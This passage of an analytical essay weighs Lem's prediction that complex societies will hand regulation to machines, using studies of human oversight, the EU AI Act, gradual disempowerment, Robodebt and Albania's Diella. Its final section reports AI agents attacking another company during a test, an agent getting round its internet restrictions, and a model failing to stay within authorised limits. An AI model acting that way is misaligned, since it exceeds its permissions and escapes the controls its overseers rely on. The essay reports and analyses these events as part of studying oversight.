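Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask how far this kind of checking extends beyond mathematics. Their goal is "verifiability without transparency", meaning that a person can decide whether to accept a claim without knowing anything about how the model produced it. In their example, a model claims that a conference timetable has no clashes. The organiser picks some of the requirements at random, such as that a particular speaker needs a particular room, and checks them against fixed records. However clever the model is, it can't make the organiser pick only the requirements that the timetable meets.

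Random checks find widespread faults faster than rare ones. If the timetable breaks 10 of its 100 requirements, about 29 random checks will have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. If it breaks only one, the organiser would do better to check all 100. A regulator's worst errors might well be rare, and a society has far more than 100 requirements.

People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang and colleagues show that each additional check makes people less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. If a person carries out each check correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one failure is enough for rejection, a true claim survives ten checks about 90 per cent of the time and fifty checks only about 60 per cent. Splitting a long argument into small steps may still be worthwhile, because each step is easier to judge. But Zhang and colleagues also cite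 earlier experiments in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Their guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, and only if somebody knows how often each check lets a false claim through. Parts of a social policy meet these conditions. People can check that a budget adds up, that no household receives the same payment twice, or that a plan doesn't use more electricity than the power stations can produce. But the question people care about most usually doesn't meet them. Whether a pension reform will leave people better off in 2050 depends on what counts as better off, which people disagree about, and on facts that nobody will have until 2050. Even then, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the reform.

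People can also judge a regulator by its results, without following its reasoning, but results take time to accumulate. A machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 decisions without an error, so 300 correct decisions are fairly good evidence that a machine's error rate is below 1 per cent. A machine that sends engineers to repair broken boilers could produce this evidence in a day, while one that sets an annual budget would need 300 years. Judging by results therefore works best for small, frequent decisions with quick effects, and worst for large, rare decisions, which are the ones Lem gives to his highest coordinators.

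### How supervisors perform in practice

A supervisor can also make a good machine perform worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together on various tasks. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than the person alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

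The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involved much less capable systems than today's. But the pattern is a bad sign for human supervision, because a regulator worth building would presumably be better at its task than the people supervising it.

This can happen with the machine that is right on 9,500 of 10,000 questions. Suppose a supervisor has no second machine and reviews every answer herself. She recognises 60 per cent of the errors, which is 300 out of 500, but also mistakes 10 per cent of the correct answers for errors, which is 950 out of 9,500. If she reverses every answer she thinks is wrong, she corrects 300 errors and creates 950 new ones, and accuracy falls from 95 to 88.5 per cent. She seems rather good at the task, but correct answers are so common that even with a low rate of false alarms, they outnumber the errors she catches. To improve on the machine, she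 has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

A supervisor could instead ask for a second opinion on the 1,250 answers she suspected. Nearly a quarter of those would be wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all answers. People can therefore help select cases that need a closer look, even when they shouldn't have the final word. In this role they have less authority than Lem's advisory board, but they contribute more than someone tossing a coin would.

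Supervision can become a formality even when the supervisors could follow every decision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling its engineers' output with AI. Programmers there propose each change to the code in a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

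The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, about 90 per cent of requests carried its label for AI-written work. The number of requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
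| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without any comment. Reviewers were probably reading less closely, though some may have left no comment because the change was fine.

Lem expected this outcome, with people formally in charge and machines checking machines, but he thought it would happen because people couldn't understand the work. These reviewers lacked time rather than ability. They were professional programmers, and most of the changes were short, with a median of 61 lines by the end. The company could have restored human review by hiring more reviewers or accepting fewer changes, though either would have reduced the gain it wanted from AI.

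The change in review had no visible effect on quality. The company didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the human reviews had never prevented many faults, or the AI reviewers caught them just as well. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss some defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. Such damage can take years to appear, as in Lem's story about the tooth medicine. The company also gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case for the technology.

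### Lem's decree and the European law

The last remedy Lem considers is a law against coordinating machines whose power to process information "disables a human controller from assessing factually the results of their activity", which he dismissed as "pure fiction". He did not say what counts as assessing a result. The law would ban most existing computers if a person had to repeat the whole calculation. If a reliable check by a simpler program were enough, it would allow the machine that planned the workshop, and even one that wrote proofs nobody could follow.

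The European Union has since adopted a law with a similar purpose. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a public benefit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

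These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and migration. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety laws.

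Article 14 requires less than Lem's decree. For example, an official who oversees a system that scores applications for housing benefit might be trained in how it works, what its error rate is and which kinds of applicant it tends to misjudge. She can read a score correctly and overrule it, but she still may not be able to tell whether a particular applicant's score is right, because it depends on hundreds of details that the system combined in a way she can't follow. This arrangement could plausibly satisfy Article 14, which requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Lem's decree would make it illegal unless she had some other way to check the score.

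The law is stricter where checking is easy. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that when a system identifies someone by biometric data such as a face, two people must generally verify the match before anyone acts on it. Nobody could search millions of photographs by eye, but most people can compare two faces, though they make mistakes. The rule gives people the part of the task they can do. It also resembles the example of the two machines and shares its weakness, because two officials who both know that the system has found a match may make the same mistake.

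*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* raises a problem that better training may not solve. People trust a system more when it is more accurate, which makes them less likely to notice when it fails. An official who reviews 50 scores a day will encounter two or three errors a day if the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If it is wrong once in 10,000 cases, she will encounter one error in about 200 working days, and after months of approving correct scores she may well miss it. The law requires companies to keep her aware of automation bias, but awareness does little to keep a bored reviewer attentive.

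Airport security has the same problem, because almost no bags contain weapons. Many airports add false images of weapons to the X-ray pictures, which keeps the staff alert and shows how many weapons they miss. An agency could similarly test its officials by planting wrong scores among the real ones. If an official caught 12 of 20, her supervision would clearly be more than nominal. But somebody has to know that the planted scores are wrong, so the test cannot cover errors that no person would recognise, such as the promotion of a tooth medicine whose only visible effect was healthier teeth.

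## Whether a complex society is forced to hand over its regulation

Lem dismissed his own decree because he expected a growing economy to require machines that people couldn't assess. This is step 5 of his argument, that an advanced society will have no real choice. But earlier in the chapter, in "Cybernetics and Sociology", he had given three reasons why people should keep such machines out of power.

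### Lem's case against ruling machines

Lem accepts that a machine could in principle regulate any complex system, but it would have to work within that system's laws. Evolution can make an animal bigger or more agile, but it can't make a whale as agile as a flea. Similarly, a machine tasked with ending a capitalist economy's booms and crises may find only measures that people reject. Lem asks how the owners of Beer's steel mill would react if its artificial brain decided to nationalise industry, or at least to halve their profits.

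His next reason is that a part of a body, such as a liver cell, needs only the information that its own job requires, while people also want to know how their society works. Lem expects a ruling machine to drift towards "cryptocracy", or rule by secrecy, as it did when it planned to treat the drinking water.

Lem argues that these conflicts could arise even if a new society and its regulator were designed together with the same goals, because a society's goals change. His last reason is that a society has more freedom than a living species. It can replace its whole political or economic system in a short time, which is a different task from keeping one system stable. People want to choose such changes themselves, and they also want to decide what their society is for, such as exploring space or redesigning the human body.

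These reasons concern what people want from their society, so they would keep most of their force even if the machine met its objective perfectly. None of them implies that the machine would regulate badly. They also apply to human governments, which keep secrets and impose unwelcome measures too.

Lem was willing to use machines for individual economic and administrative tasks, and to simulate social processes so that scientists could learn from them. But he wrote that the decision and the plan of action "should always remain in human hands".

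### A regulator that only gives advice

In "Doubts and Antinomies" Lem describes how people might lose control anyway. The machines at first watch over a few important processes but end up running practically all of social life. They do not desire power, though people may accuse them of greed. Lem compares the result to a person whose every cell and enzyme takes instructions from a centre outside the body. This person might be stronger and live longer, but would still find the arrangement unnatural.

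Lem then considers a weaker regulator that only gives advice. People can keep the final decision forever, but whenever they depart from the machine's advice, they find that they should have followed it. After "several painful lessons" they behave like an obedient child. Lem alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus tells the Cyclops that his name is Nobody, because people in this society obey even though nobody gives them orders.

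Lem's preference and his prediction don't contradict each other, and he may have written them at different times. The most likely link between them is the exception he made for individual tasks. Suppose a country puts one machine in charge of the railways, another of electricity and a third of hospital supplies. Each of these decisions follows Lem's advice. When the machines need the same power or money, deciding which one gets it looks like one more administrative task. Lem gives no rule for when a collection of such tasks amounts to regulating the whole society.

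The advisory regulator also weakens step 4 of Lem's argument, which claims that human supervision would be merely nominal. People can learn from the painful results of ignoring the machine's advice only if they can tell afterwards that the advice would have been better. If they can tell, they can judge the machine by its results, and their supervision is more than nominal. Large and rare decisions seldom allow this comparison, so people would obey the machine on those out of trust rather than experience.

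A government that always obeys the machine also stops learning from its own decisions. Suppose it overrules the machine ten times and later regrets eight of those decisions. If it then always follows the advice, it gives up the two cases in ten where it was right and has no way to notice if the machine's advice gets worse. A country with 200 districts could let ten of them, chosen at random each year, decide without the machine. If those ten started to do better than the rest, the government would have a warning. This would work for road repairs or school timetables, but not for a national currency.

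A society can refuse good advice. It might prefer to make some of its own mistakes, as many people do when they ignore a doctor. For step 5 to hold, something has to make refusing too damaging.

### Competition without Lem's premise

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a reason that doesn't depend on variety. They observe that economies and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think a more important and more easily overlooked cause is that these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour.

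If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, people would lose income and bargaining power together. Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less reason to listen to them. An automated police force would remove another limit on governments, because human officers can refuse an order.

Competition can lead companies to hand planning over to software even if people could do the job perfectly well. For example, a supermarket chain might spend 4 coins on human planners and 93 on everything else for every 100 coins of sales, which leaves a profit of 3. A rival that replaces its planners with software costing 1 coin can sell the same goods for 97 and still make 3. If the first chain matches that price and keeps its planners, its profit falls to zero. It can't afford to keep them, even though they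 understood the whole business and made no mistakes.

| | Lem | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why people adopt the machines | Regulation becomes too complex for a human brain | Rivals who use them work faster or more cheaply |
| Whether anyone can understand them | No | Perhaps, but it makes little difference |
| How people lose influence | They can't judge the machines' decisions | Companies and states no longer need them |
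| What could prevent it | A society simple enough for people to run | Agreement among rivals, or institutions that serve people without needing them |

Either of the two arguments can apply to a society without the other. A world government would have no rivals to compete with, but if Lem is right, it would still need regulators beyond human understanding. A small island might be simple enough for its inhabitants to run, but it could still lose its independence to a neighbour with an automated navy.

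Kulveit and colleagues also agree with Lem on some points. They expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, which is very close to Lem's advisory regulator. They think anyone who reviews the machines' decisions may have to rely on more AI to do it. They also share Lem's doubts about prohibitions, but give a better reason for them. The more value is lost by limiting AI, the more a company or country gains by evading the limit, so they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. The EU's decision to postpone its rules on human oversight fits this view, though it has not repealed them.

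Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could correct another. If people lose their wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But then the state would no longer depend on people's taxes, and people would depend on its payments. The economy might not give a clear warning either. In a simplified model they include, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

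Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not show that a complex society is forced to hand over its regulation. They describe what they expect by default and say that people can still intervene. They also assume that AI will be able to replace people in nearly every kind of mental work. If people remained essential for some of it, they would keep some bargaining power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios treat technology as the cause and society as something that merely absorbs the effects. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the opposition that a change of this size would provoke, perhaps well before it arrived. People respond to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička also cites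 the historian Alex Roland, for whom an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* hardly discusses organised resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they argue that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think the future is less predictable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. A frightened government might also respond to unrest by automating its police.

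Competitive pressure also varies. A pension office that keeps its human staff doesn't lose clients to another pension office, and voters can decide to pay for the slower service. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have other reasons to adopt AI, including lower costs, firmer control over their own administration and rivalry with other states. Of these, only rivalry comes close to forcing governments to adopt it, and it is strongest in defence.

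### Whether good results are enough

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that handing a society's decisions to computer programs could be wrong even if the society did well out of it. "Algocracy" means government in which computer programs make or shape public decisions. Danaher modelled his argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that knowing best doesn't by itself give anybody the right to rule. He held that besides good results, public decisions need a procedure that people can take part in and understand, and that opaque programs leave less room for both.

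Suppose a program that is right in 99 cases out of 100 refuses a woman housing benefit. She has good evidence that the decision is correct but no reason that she could dispute. If an official had told her that her income was 50 coins above the limit, she could have shown that the figure was out of date. She is in the same position if an official signs the refusal on a machine's advice but cannot explain it. Danaher's objection therefore applies to Lem's advisory regulator as well as to his ruling machine.

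But people accept some opaque procedures. A jury in an English court gives no reasons for its verdict, and few people think this alone makes the verdict illegitimate. The jurors are ordinary citizens, the trial is public, and parliament can change the rules. So opacity seems to matter most when people also have no say in who decides and no practical way to take the power back.

Danaher was pessimistic about both responses he considered. Resisting algocracy means giving up its benefits, and accommodating it, for instance by training people to review the programs, may fail as the programs become more complex. An optimal plan with a simple proof, like the one for the workshop, would answer much of his objection because anybody could check the reason for it, but few public decisions come with such a proof.

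### What governments have handed over

Lem expected complexity to force governments to delegate. In practice, some have delegated decisions to very simple programs. From 2016, Australia used one to recover supposed welfare overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The program spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, and properly claimed benefits in the other half, appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year. The program then sent her a bill for money she didn't owe. Anyone could understand the calculation, and the government could have kept using human staff to check it. The handover was reversible, but the government took about three years to reverse it. It gave up the method in 2019 after a legal challenge and later repaid people.

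Albania seemed to go much further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system named Diella as a minister. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped citizens use a government website. Rama said it would award all public contracts, and DW quotes his promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that he described Albania as "a nation of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and said that technology has no friends. His reason had little to do with complexity, and it fits Lem's argument less well than that of Kulveit and colleagues, who list freedom from corruption among the attractions of AI for governments. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that without honest people to run it, the system could become a black box that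 centralised power.

The government delegated much less than it had announced. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and he later said he wasn't delegating final decisions. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that after a year, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said the project was in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. In a case about rigged tenders, prosecutors had charged the director of the agency that built Diella, but they had no evidence that anyone had misused Diella itself.

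Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports the court's view that Diella is a tool without legal personality, and that using a tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Responsibility stays with the official who holds that power. The court also requires human oversight and, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the court found it had no jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen, so it didn't rule that the appointment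 was constitutional.

By November 2026 Rama had presented a new procurement system and a second AI system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, anybody with doubts could check the process by hand. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page, says that humans will still make the decisions. Diella is to oversee the technical specifications, the price limits and the evaluation of bids.

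Lem expected machines to make the decisions while people kept their titles, but in Albania people have so far kept the decisions even though a machine received the title. Overseeing the evaluation of bids could still give Diella considerable influence. If it ranked 20 bids and an official read only the best three before choosing one, the machine would have done almost two thirds of the selecting, though the official made the final decision. In Ashby's terms, picking one bid out of 20 takes 4.3 bits of selection, and the official's choice of one out of three would supply only 1.6 of them. Whether this happens will depend on how often anyone reads the other 17 bids.

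The same government page undermines the idea that Albania had to use AI. Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31 per cent of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent. People achieved that before Diella had any clear role in tenders. The figures come from the government, and the prosecutors' case shows that officials can rig a tender that looks competitive. Even so, Albania had other ways to improve its procurement when it chose to use AI.

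### Whether AI companies can hold back

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are under more competitive pressure than any procurement office, so their behaviour is a harder test. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of reasoning.

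Later that year, companies did pause. OpenAI found in July that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. After an agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume only with better safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a successor, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

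These pauses count against the strongest version of step 5, because companies with a great deal to lose stopped work though no law forced them to. They also partly support Jedlička, since the incidents led to resistance as well as more development. But most of the pauses were short. In a race, a company that is six weeks ahead can stop for two weeks and still lead, but it can't stop for six months unless its rivals stop too.

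There was still no agreement on that scale in early October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but it deals with internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court.

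Even a long pause would test only part of Lem's prediction. OpenAI stopped because its systems had visibly done something wrong, and it expected to continue once it had fixed the problem. But the owners of Lem's regulator would have to refuse the machine because nobody could assess it, even though it seemed to work well and their competitors were still using theirs.
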